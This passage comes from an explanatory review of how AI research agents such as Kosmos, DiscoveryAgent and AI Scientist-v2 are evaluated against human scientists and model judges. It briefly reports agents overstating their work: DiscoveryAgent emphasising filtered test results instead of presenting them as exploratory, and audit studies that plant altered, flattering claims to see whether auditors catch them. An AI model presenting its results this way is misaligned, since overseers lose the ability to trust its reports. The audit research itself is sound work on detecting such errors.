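Checking accuracy doesn't change the ratio, because both sides make errors equally often. Merging duplicates halves the agent's lead, since it reported the same link between heat and deaths separately for each species. Many of its remaining findings are textbook facts about algae. An evaluator who stops at the second step would report that the agent produces ten times as much as the biologists, but completing all the steps would put the biologists slightly ahead, without accounting for the cost of each finding.

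The agent's findings and the biologists' findings have to go through the same steps. If the evaluator filters only the agent's and accepts all ten of the biologists', the final ratio is 3 to 10.

### How scientists checked Kosmos

Kosmos is Edison Scientific's research agent for data analysis. The company shares senior researchers with FutureHouse. A scientist gives Kosmos a data set and a broad objective, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks that analyse the data or search the literature. It adds the results to a shared store of information, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports, in which each statement links to code or a publication.

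Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, literature or interpretation. Scientists marked each statement as supported or refuted without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for it. If a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again. The scientists marked 79.4% of the 102 statements as supported.

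| Type of statement | Supported | What the scientist did |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | Repeated the analysis independently; the exact numbers did not have to match |
| Literature | 82.1% | Looked for support in published papers |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | Judged whether the inference was reasonable, assuming that the results behind it were correct |

These percentages are consistent with counts of 47 of 55 analyses, 23 of 28 literature claims and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

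The breakdown is more useful than the overall figure for counting new knowledge. A literature claim that passes the check has already been published, so the fourth step excludes it. A data analysis result may be new, but on its own it is usually an observation. Most mechanisms and insights are interpretations, which were the least accurate category. The 57.9% figure for interpretations may be too high, because the scientists had to assume that the underlying results were right. If those results are correct about 85% of the time and the two kinds of error are independent, only about half of the interpretations are both sound and based on a correct result.

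The refuted statements included both kinds of error. Kosmos reported a strong link between two substances in mouse brains, but it had apparently mixed up some of the animals' values, and the scientist who repeated the analysis found no significant link. In another case, it found that a type of fat made up 31% of certain membrane lipids in cooled mice and 30% in mice kept warm, and took this as a sign that the brain adapts its membranes to the cold. The evaluator doubted that such a small difference meant anything, particularly because untreated mice fell in between. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to mistake statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones. They also point out that their check doesn't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to produce an interesting result.

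### Valuable findings and "six months" of research

Mitchener and colleagues asked the academic groups that had worked with Kosmos to review its reports after 5, 10 and 20 cycles and count the findings they considered valuable or significant. The count rose roughly in a straight line up to 20 cycles, the longest run in this test.

This comes close to the fifth step, but the number is the collaborating groups' own estimate. The groups knew that an AI system had written the reports, and the evaluators included several of the paper's co-authors. They did not count valuable findings in comparable human reports, so there is no human baseline. They also rated novelty and depth of reasoning, mostly favourably, but only for the findings they had already picked out as valuable.

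The claim that one run does six months of research comes from the same groups. They were asked to imagine that the data arrived on 1 January and to estimate how long their laboratory would usually need, without AI tools, to produce findings like those in the report. The estimate was in calendar time and included reading, thinking and analysis. The seven answers averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. A laboratory rarely spends six months on one data set alone, so the figure probably overstates the hours of work. However, the groups were also asked how many full-time staff the project would need.

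Mitchener and colleagues calculated a second figure from what Kosmos did. They allowed an expert 15 minutes for each paper and 2 hours for each data analysis, with 174 working hours in a month. For an average run, this gives:

(1,500 papers × 0.25 hours + 166 analyses × 2 hours) ÷ 174 hours per month ≈ 4.1 months

Reading 1,500 papers accounts for more than half of that time, but a specialist who already knows the field would read far fewer. The calculation therefore measures how long a person would need to repeat everything Kosmos did, which may be much longer than they would need to reach the same findings.

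The groups' time estimates also roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, so in their judgement output grew more slowly than the number of cycles.

### The seven discoveries

Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries in detail, each from a different data set.

| Subject | What Kosmos concluded | Relation to human work |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled mouse brains | The brain appears to save energy by recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Reproduces a result that was unpublished at the time |
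| Perovskite solar cells | Humidity during the heating step does most to determine whether a cell works | Reproduces a preprint |
| Nerve connections | In several species, most neurons have a moderate number of connections and a few have very many, in a log-normal distribution | Reproduces a preprint |
| Heart scarring | High blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring | Adds evidence of cause to a known correlation |
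| Type 2 diabetes | A protective genetic variant may act through the gene *SSR1* | Adds support to an existing finding |
| Alzheimer's disease | Proteins of the matrix around cells decline sharply after the protein tau has begun to build up in a neuron | Applies a new method for putting the events in order |
| Ageing brain | Vulnerable neurons lose enzymes that normally hide an "eat me" signal from immune cells | New |

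The first three are useful for validation because the scientists could compare Kosmos's answers with their own. In the mouse study, Kosmos's estimates for the 15 leading substances were almost identical to the human ones. But specialists already knew these results, so the fourth step would exclude the main conclusions. The solar-cell report also contained a new finding, that the cell's current fell steadily as solvent vapour increased, and the researchers later confirmed it. An evaluator who counted the whole report as one discovery and discarded it as known would have missed this finding.

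Mitchener and colleagues describe only the last of the other four as a clinically relevant discovery that human researchers had missed. The same pattern appeared more weakly in another group's mouse data, and human samples showed a comparable trend. These checks all compare gene activity. A direct test of the mechanism would be to disable the enzymes in young neurons and see whether immune cells then attack them.

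People also did some of the work. For the Alzheimer's study, the researchers compared reports from cycles 8 and 35, found the earlier one more coherent, and wrote new titles and summaries for its discoveries before Kosmos produced the final report. The seven cases are selected successes, so they can't show how often a run yields a discovery.

### False findings on both sides

The biologists in the lake example got two findings in ten wrong, which may understate how often people make such errors. In a 2018 study by Zgraggen and colleagues, most of the insights that human analysts reported were false.

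Honest and competent analysts can produce mostly false findings simply by testing many patterns. Suppose an analyst tests 100 possible relationships in a data set, of which only two are real. If the analyst has an 80% chance of detecting each real relationship and uses the usual 5% significance threshold, the expected result is 1.6 true findings and 4.9 false ones, so about three quarters of the findings are false. Scientists usually test such patterns further before they publish, so the error rate of these initial findings shouldn't be applied to a human baseline made up of finished papers.

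Agents face the same problem and can run many more tests. In the diabetes study, Kosmos checked whether any of twelve regulatory proteins was linked to a group of five genes, and found one link with a p-value of 0.042. Unless Kosmos had corrected for the number of tests, chance alone would produce a result this strong in about one test in 24. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a scientist choose the hypothesis for each round of research, and reports a similar problem with it. On a genetics project, the system often ran large numbers of tests and emphasised those that passed strict filters, instead of presenting the work as exploratory.

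To catch such errors, Queen and colleagues built separate audit agents that can search the whole record of a research run, including the code, intermediate results and reasoning, and answer a scientist's questions about it. An audit of the genetics project showed that the system had defined families of related genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" belonged to one family. This error undermined the conclusion of that round.

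Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people find errors. They generated a paper from one of the system's runs, planted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs, and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the audit agents and the full record.

| Result | Paper and code only | With audit agents |
|---|---|---|
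| Errors reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of reported errors that matched a planted one | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The second row is the basis of their claim that scientists with audit agents find 14 times as many valid errors. The ratio is fragile because the four reviewers without audit agents found only one planted error between them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been seven. Only the reviewers with audit agents had the logs, and some errors may have been much harder to find without them. An error counts as valid here only if it was planted, so the reports that matched no planted error may include real mistakes in the paper as well as false alarms.

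The difference is still large enough to suggest that reading a paper and its code for an hour is a poor way to check an agent's findings. A second experiment, which used models as auditors instead of people, supports this. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three systems, including Kosmos, and altered 25 in each set to make the results look better. The best auditor identified DiscoveryAgent's altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 out of 1 when it had the full record of the work, but only 0.268 when it had just the report. It scored 0.135 with Kosmos's report. False claims can evidently look plausible in a report, so evaluators need either the research record or the data to repeat the analysis, as the scientists who checked Kosmos did.

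### How widely agents' ideas spread

Repetition is harder to spot than error because a correct claim is still correct when repeated. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang used five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They used five methods, ranging from a single prompt to a tournament in which agents rank and revise competing hypotheses. Each run started with five related papers and a request for something novel. Most systems could also search for more papers from before the cut-off date.

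To measure spread, Tang and Yang used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The breadth of a set of ideas is the average distance between them:

breadth = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of ideas

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so the distance between two identical ideas is 0. Tang and Yang also measured how far the ideas were from their starting papers, how well they anticipated the next year's research and how often other scientists cited similar papers.

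| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

For breadth, the human papers are the starting papers. For the other measures, they are later papers that cite at least one starting paper.

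Using a variety of agents helped only a little. The average distance was 0.572 between ideas from different systems and 0.570 between ideas from different models, both still below the human figure. GPT-5.4, the only model in the study that wasn't a fairly small open one, had the lowest breadth, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the corresponding human papers. Most of the novelty was in method. A language model that compared the ideas with their starting papers found a new method in 90.4% of them, but a new research question in only 10.5%.

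The four gaps are not equally convincing. An embedding reflects a text's style as well as its subject, so the uniform prose of language models could account for part of the difference in breadth. A later human paper may cite one of the starting papers only in passing and deal with something else, which increases its distance. The citation comparison is the weakest. An untested idea has no citations, so Tang and Yang gave each idea the average score of the 20 most similar human papers. For real papers, this estimate correlates only weakly with the paper's own score (0.155).

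The 7.5% gap in breadth could come from heavy repetition, or from ideas that are all distinct but slightly closer together, because even heavy repetition lowers the average distance only a little. Suppose an agent submits 100 ideas, made up of ten ideas repeated ten times each. Only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs consist of two copies of the same idea, so the breadth is just 9% lower than for 100 different ideas spaced equally far apart. Breadth can therefore show that agents explore less widely, but not how many of their ideas to count.

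*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct hypotheses directly. Its program first groups hypotheses with similar embeddings. It then takes one hypothesis from each of two groups, breaks both down into context, variables and relationship, and repeatedly asks GPT-4o whether they are equivalent. If more than 70% of the answers are yes, it merges the groups. This produces a count, but one that depends on the 70% threshold and on how GPT-4o judges equivalence.

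### Surprise as an automatic measure

The last two steps, removing known findings and keeping those worth pursuing, take the most expert time. A Kosmos report contains roughly 75 to 100 claims, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to tell whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant. Expert opinion also has limits. Kirgis and colleagues used two unpublished papers, whose authors thought some of the agents' minor findings were relevant even though the agents had not really answered the research questions.

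AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses surprise as a substitute. The system receives a data set without a research question, proposes hypotheses and tests them by writing code. It then looks for results that change a language model's mind:

1. Before the test, the program asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts the yes answers, a.
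2. It runs the test, shows the model the result and asks n times again, which gives b yes answers.
3. It estimates the model's belief before and after:

belief before = (1 + a) ÷ (2 + n)

belief after = (1 + a + b) ÷ (2 + 2n)

A result counts as surprising if the belief moves to the other side of 50%. Suppose the program asks ten times before the test and ten times after it, and gets two yes answers before and nine after. The belief rises from 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, to 12 ÷ 22, or 55%, so the result counts. With seven yes answers after the test, the belief would reach only 45%, and the result would not count. Agarwal and colleagues call the size of the shift "Bayesian surprise". They measure it by comparing the full distributions behind these averages using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

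The program uses surprise to decide where to search next. It arranges the hypotheses in a tree, returns more often to branches that have produced surprises, and sometimes tries neglected ones. On 21 data sets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each, this strategy produced 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods using the same model.

In a separate study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the discoveries classed as surprising for the model also surprised domain experts. This agreement is encouraging, but its value depends on how often the other results surprised the experts. The model's surprise would be very useful for selecting findings if that figure were 20%, but hardly useful if it were 60%.

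The score also depends on the model's knowledge. A fact that every specialist learned as a student may count as surprising with GPT-4o but not with a newer model, so surprise counts from different models aren't comparable. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores the limits of the model's knowledge, but they expect those limits to approach the limits of human knowledge as models improve.

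Better models would not remove the need to check for accuracy. A programming mistake can produce a result that nobody expected, as happened when Kosmos mixed up the mice. A search that favors surprising results will tend to collect such mistakes along with discoveries.

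## Judging the quality of research ideas

Surprise is a substitute for expert opinion. When the output is an untested idea, researchers can collect expert ratings directly and in large numbers. They can use these ratings to learn what scientists value in machine-generated ideas and as a standard for testing model judges.

### Separate scales

An overall score hides what the rater liked about an idea, so studies usually ask for several scores and describe what the points on each scale mean. Bao and colleagues used three scales from 1 to 9:

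| Scale | 1 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Rephrases the background material | Adds new ideas, but expected ones | Follows an unconventional line of reasoning, with important implications if true |
| Feasibility | Nobody could measure the variables or design a test | The rater can roughly outline a test | The rater can readily picture the experiment |
| Probability | Incoherent and very likely false | As likely true as false | Very likely true even without a test |

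A hypothesis can rate high on one scale and low on another. In a practice question, participants had to say whether it was more probable that regular exercise reduces the risk of heart disease or that drinking two litres of soda a day improves older people's memory. The exercise hypothesis is highly probable but not new, while the soda hypothesis would be easy to test but is probably false.

The scientists here do not rate importance separately. It is part of the description of a 9 for novelty, and of a fourth question on how likely the scientist would be to study the hypothesis for a new paper. Raters in other studies judge "excitement", meaning the impact they expect. Novelty scores from two studies may therefore measure different things.

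### A blind comparison with human ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. All the ideas were for new ways to prompt language models, which researchers can test with little computing power. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or computer code, and an agent then produced an idea on the same topic, so neither side could gain by picking more exciting topics.

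The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it retrieved papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and discarded near-duplicates, which left about 200. It ranked these in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Reviewers saw 49 of its top-ranked ideas and 49 that Si had picked by hand from its output, with 17 ideas in both sets.

Writing style could have revealed which ideas were human, so the humans and the agent filled in the same template, and a model rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the agent's were right half the time, no better than guessing. But the agent's proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones, which may have made them look more thorough.

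Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10. In total, they wrote 298 reviews.

| Mean score | Human ideas | Agent's top-ranked ideas | Agent's ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviews of the same idea are not independent, and some reviewers are stricter than others, so Si and colleagues ran three tests. The first counted every review separately, the second averaged the reviews of each idea, and the third compared each reviewer's scores for the agent's ideas and the human ideas. The agent's ideas scored significantly higher for novelty in all three. In the third test, 70 reviewers gave the agent's top-ranked ideas 0.94 more points for novelty on average. Feasibility and expected effectiveness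 showed no significant difference in any test. The overall score was significantly higher only for the agent's ideas that Si had picked, and only in two of the tests.

The human ideas were probably not their writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared ideas selected from thousands of machine-generated ones with fairly typical human ideas.

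The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to identify the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half sorted them the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement by the same measure was 66.0% at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% for submissions about language models to the ICLR conference in 2024. Conference reviewers can read experimental results, which probably makes agreement easier. Averages over a hundred reviews can still show a difference between two groups of ideas, but the score of any single idea is unreliable.

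### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether ideas from the 2024 study were as good as their scores suggested. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea (19 projects) or one from the agent (24 projects), without telling them which it was. Each researcher had three months and spent 103 hours on average, then submitted the code and a four-page paper. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method.

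Fifty-eight experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the results, four or five for each project. They rated the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for the agent's), so poor execution is unlikely to explain the scores of the agent's ideas.

| Mean score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after | p-value for the difference in change |
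|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 0.004 |

The study by Si and colleagues shows fairly clearly that the agent's ideas lost their lead over the human ideas after execution, but only suggests that they ended up behind. The agent's ideas fell further on every scale. On excitement, the gap shifted by 1.84 points, from a 1.25-point lead for the agent's ideas to a 0.59-point lead for the human ones. After execution, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality when every review counted separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence. When each project counted once, none of the differences after execution was significant.

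Scores before execution also predicted scores afterwards poorly. Across the four scales, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.17 for the agent's ideas and from −0.08 to 0.21 for the human ones. These figures are imprecise because there were only about twenty projects on each side, but they provide no evidence that the first reviewers could identify the ideas that would score well once executed.

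Reviewers of a proposal often assume that the method will work. Several wrote that the idea would make a good paper if the experiments succeeded. Suppose an idea would deserve 8 points if it worked and 2 if it failed, and has a 30% chance of working. Its expected score is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8. This assumption favours bold proposals over modest ones that are more likely to work.

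Reviewers of a proposal also overlook weaknesses that become obvious in a finished project. After execution, they criticised missing comparisons with established methods, heavy computing requirements and results that would not generalise, all of which they had hardly mentioned before. Some plans were also impractical. One of the agent's ideas earned high excitement scores largely because it promised a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out had a model judge the answers instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations from six of the agent's ideas and none of the human ideas. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

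The evidence covers one narrow kind of research and a model from 2024, so the size of the drop may not apply to current agents. But a method is hard to judge before anyone has tried it, whichever model proposed it.

### Scientists rate ideas based on their own papers

Bao and colleagues did without a human comparison group but used a much larger and more varied set of raters. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, its background and the authors' hypotheses. One puzzle is why borrowers repay more reliably when a whole group is liable for the loan. The human hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure one another.

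Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. To prevent leaks, Bao and colleagues discarded any background with a sentence that closely resembled the authors' hypotheses. Each author received five proposals, chosen to differ from one another. At least two came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and at least two from ordinary chat models.

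Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants resembled non-participants in age, publications, citations and previous research involving AI. But only about 6% of those invited took part, so scientists with strong opinions about AI may still be overrepresented.

Authors know their own puzzle better than any outside reviewer, but this design has limitations. Only one person rated each idea, so the ratings don't show how far two scientists would have agreed. The scientists knew that the ideas came from AI, and the survey warned them that some might be intentionally weak. They rated no ideas from other people, so the ratings show what scientists look for in an AI-generated idea but not whether a colleague would have proposed a better one.

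### What the scientists preferred

Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings with that scientist's own average, so that generous raters would not distort the result. One extra point for probability raised willingness to pursue an idea by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. In the 2024 study, by contrast, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The difference may arise because those reviewers judged proposals that somebody else would carry out, whereas Bao and colleagues asked scientists what they would work on themselves.

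Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between an AI idea and the scientist's own hypotheses. An increase of 0.1 was associated with ratings about a third of a point higher for probability, a quarter of a point higher for feasibility and a third of a point lower for novelty. Some of this is reasonable, because scientists who have tested a hypothesis often have evidence for similar ones. But even among ideas with equal ratings on all three scales, scientists were more willing to pursue those that resembled their own. This supports the concern that graders in shadow evaluations favour their own approach.

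Social scientists gave the AI ideas the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst where scholars hold competing interpretations and there is no consensus to imitate. Social scientists may also rate ideas more strictly than other scientists do. Each scientist rated ideas only in their own field, so the ratings can't separate the two explanations.

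Medical researchers were the most willing to pursue the ideas, scoring about 8% higher than social scientists. Seniority accounts for much of the gap between fields. In the social sciences, the most cited scientists were 0.51 points less willing than the least cited, compared with a difference of 0.06 to 0.12 points in other fields. Senior scientists were less willing even though they did not rate the quality of the ideas lower. Biologists and medical researchers gave more weight to probability than social scientists did, possibly because they lose more when an experiment fails.

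### Missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis states that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated, for example that smaller classes do not improve pupils' science results. This is valuable when people expect the opposite. Bao and colleagues trained a program to recognise null hypotheses and found that human authors rarely proposed them, and that every model did so even less often, including research systems that could search the web for existing expectations to challenge.

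They attribute the shortage of null claims to the models' training data. Scientists publish positive findings more readily than negative ones, and leave much of what they know about failed approaches in notebooks and conversations. A model trained on published text therefore sees few null claims, and produces even fewer.

The true gap between the models and humans could be smaller than the measured one. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors may have adopted a null hypothesis after seeing their data, while the models had no data. The program's 99.5% accuracy was also measured on hypotheses written by a model, and the program may be less accurate on those written by humans. Even with these problems, it is unlikely that all 26 models fell below the human rate by accident.

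Bao and colleagues also searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences for null claims. The share of papers without any had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They attribute the reversal to language models. The timing fits, but the rise could have other causes, and the analysis doesn't show which authors used a model to choose their hypotheses.

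### Model judges of ideas

A study on this scale is too expensive to repeat for every new agent, so a reliable model judge would be useful. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues tested five automated judges on telling the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter. The best judge was right 53.3% of the time and the worst 43.3%, compared with 56.1% agreement between human reviewers.

The newer judges that Bao and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, also did poorly. They used the same scales as the scientists, but no judge's scores correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores (0.35²). The judges scored most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale, whereas scientists often gave very high or very low scores. Explicitly telling the judges to use extreme scores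 hardly helped.

This bunching makes the scores nearly useless for ranking. Bao and colleagues checked, for 5,000 pairs of ideas, whether each judge gave the higher score to the idea that the scientist had preferred. For novelty, the three judges did so in only 30% to 43% of pairs. Ties counted as failures, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that the judges favoured the wrong idea. When asked directly which of the two ideas was more novel, the same judges agreed with the scientist in 53% to 61% of pairs. However, their answers were unstable when the question was reworded without changing its meaning.

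For comparison, Bao and colleagues found in reviews of 26,731 conference submissions that when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer had the same preference 61.0% of the time. They conclude that existing automated evaluators fall short of this, but the best direct comparison on novelty was about level with it. The 61.0% figure is also a loose benchmark, because it concerns complete papers and not the ideas in the survey.

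Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, did better after training on the scientists' ratings. It predicted the preferred idea in 62% to 69% of pairs in biology and 62% to 67% in the social sciences, depending on the scale. The model also received the scientist's own hypotheses, so it may have learned to favour familiar ideas as the scientists do. Even a judge that predicted expert opinion perfectly would share the weakness that the execution study found in expert opinion.

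### Model judges of finished papers

A model has more to check when it judges a finished paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the official human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from these reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct, scored the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether those with at least some significance had sufficient evidence.

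| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Sufficient evidence | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The last column counts criticisms that were correct, had the highest significance and gave sufficient evidence. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer in this column is statistically significant (p = 0.009), while the other two agents were about level with that reviewer. The agents could list at most five criticisms for each paper, whereas human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues think the limit made the test stricter for the agents, but it probably raised the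 agents' percentages, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out minor points.

The experts' most common complaint about the agents, made in 54 of 260 comments on weaknesses, was that an agent did not know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail to reproduce the analysis, but experiments at the CERN laboratory normally keep that material internal. In another 46 comments, experts complained that an agent demanded too much, and in 37 that it claimed something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, objected that an air quality study had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation.

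The experts also praised the agents for checking statistics and reading code, which human reviewers often have no time to do. Similarly, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research in which model-written reviews focused on technical validity and neglected novelty. A model judge may therefore be more useful for finding errors in an agent's paper than for deciding whether its idea was worth pursuing.

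Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could rate the criticisms in place of the 45 experts. Two experts had independently rated 908 of the criticisms, which provides a human standard.

| Agreement on | Two experts | Claude Opus 4.7 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Significance (three levels) | 59.9% | 56.7% |
| Sufficient evidence | 88.0% | 85.6% |

The model appears to match the experts, but the figures for correctness are less impressive than they look. The experts called about 89% of the criticisms correct, so a judge that approved every one would agree with them about 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

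kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two experts agreed on 85.8% of the criticisms, but two raters who each said "correct" at random 89% of the time would agree on about 80%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.858 − 0.803) ÷ (1 − 0.803), or 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one expert rejected, both rejected only about 36. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most answers fall in one category and comes to 0.82. It is high because the experts often approved the same criticisms, even though they agreed little on which ones to reject. Agreement percentages alone don't show that a model can decide what to reject, which is the harder part of the work.

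Using several model judges helps less than using several people, because models tend to make the same points as each other. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different agents' reviews of a paper, about 21% of the pairs raised the same objection to the same part, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Some of this difference arises because the agents list fewer criticisms and concentrate on the main problems. Still, averaging two models' verdicts, as EurekaBench does, may provide less information than averaging two independent ones.

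## Comparing whole papers

A finished paper combines a question, experiments and an argument, so a reader can judge an agent's research as a whole. Conferences already judge papers this way through peer review, and developers have used peer review to test their research agents.

### Acceptance as a measure

The best-known case is AI Scientist-v2, a 2025 system from Sakana AI. It organises its experiments as a tree, extends the most promising branches and needs no code template from a person. One of its three manuscripts for a workshop at the ICLR conference scored above the acceptance threshold. Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, usually with lower standards than the main programme. Kirgis and colleagues also cite Zochi, whose developer, Intology, reported an acceptance at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. People helped to prepare that manuscript, review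 it before submission and answer the reviewers.

An accepted paper shows that a system can produce acceptable work, but not how often it does. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) cites earlier systems that produced workshop-quality papers for under $15 each. At that price, if reviewers would accept one in ten of a system's papers, a developer could produce twenty for less than $300 and have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one acceptance. Unless the developer also reports the rejections, readers can't tell this system from one whose papers are accepted nine times in ten.

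Some developers report their failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents, built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, that worked on four research ideas. Three ideas failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors.

That conference received 315 submissions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that 253 of them were complete. Three language models scored each complete paper from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the models' reviews. The experts accepted 48 papers, which is 61% of those they read and 19% of the complete submissions, and rejected 31. They did not read the other 174 complete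 papers, so the models may have turned away good work. People could also contribute to the papers, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure what agents can do alone.

Chance also affects each decision. In the two NeurIPS experiments with separate committees, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. If each committee accepts 25 of the same 100 papers and they disagree on about 25, the second rejects 12 or 13 of the papers that the first accepts, or about half. Two committees that accepted papers at random would disagree on 37 or 38. The real committees did better than that, but whether a particular paper gets in still depends heavily on who reads it. Three papers are too few for this luck to average out, though hundreds would be enough.

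Reviewers may also lack the time or expertise to find serious faults. Conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, often poorly, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. So an agent's paper can pass review with an error that someone who had worked on the question would notice.

### Agents and the questions of two unpublished papers

In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents answered the research questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The papers' authors graded the answers as they would a conference submission.

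One question was about language models' "personas", which are stable patterns of behaviour that affect how a model acts in new situations. The agent had to find out whether researchers can split a persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent also had to test whether the traits affected a behaviour it had not directly trained.

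The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that reads table rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows without further training. If the new rows are different, for example because a hospital has begun to treat another kind of patient, its accuracy can fall without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, without access to the correct answers for the new rows. The design also had to exploit something particular to this type of model.

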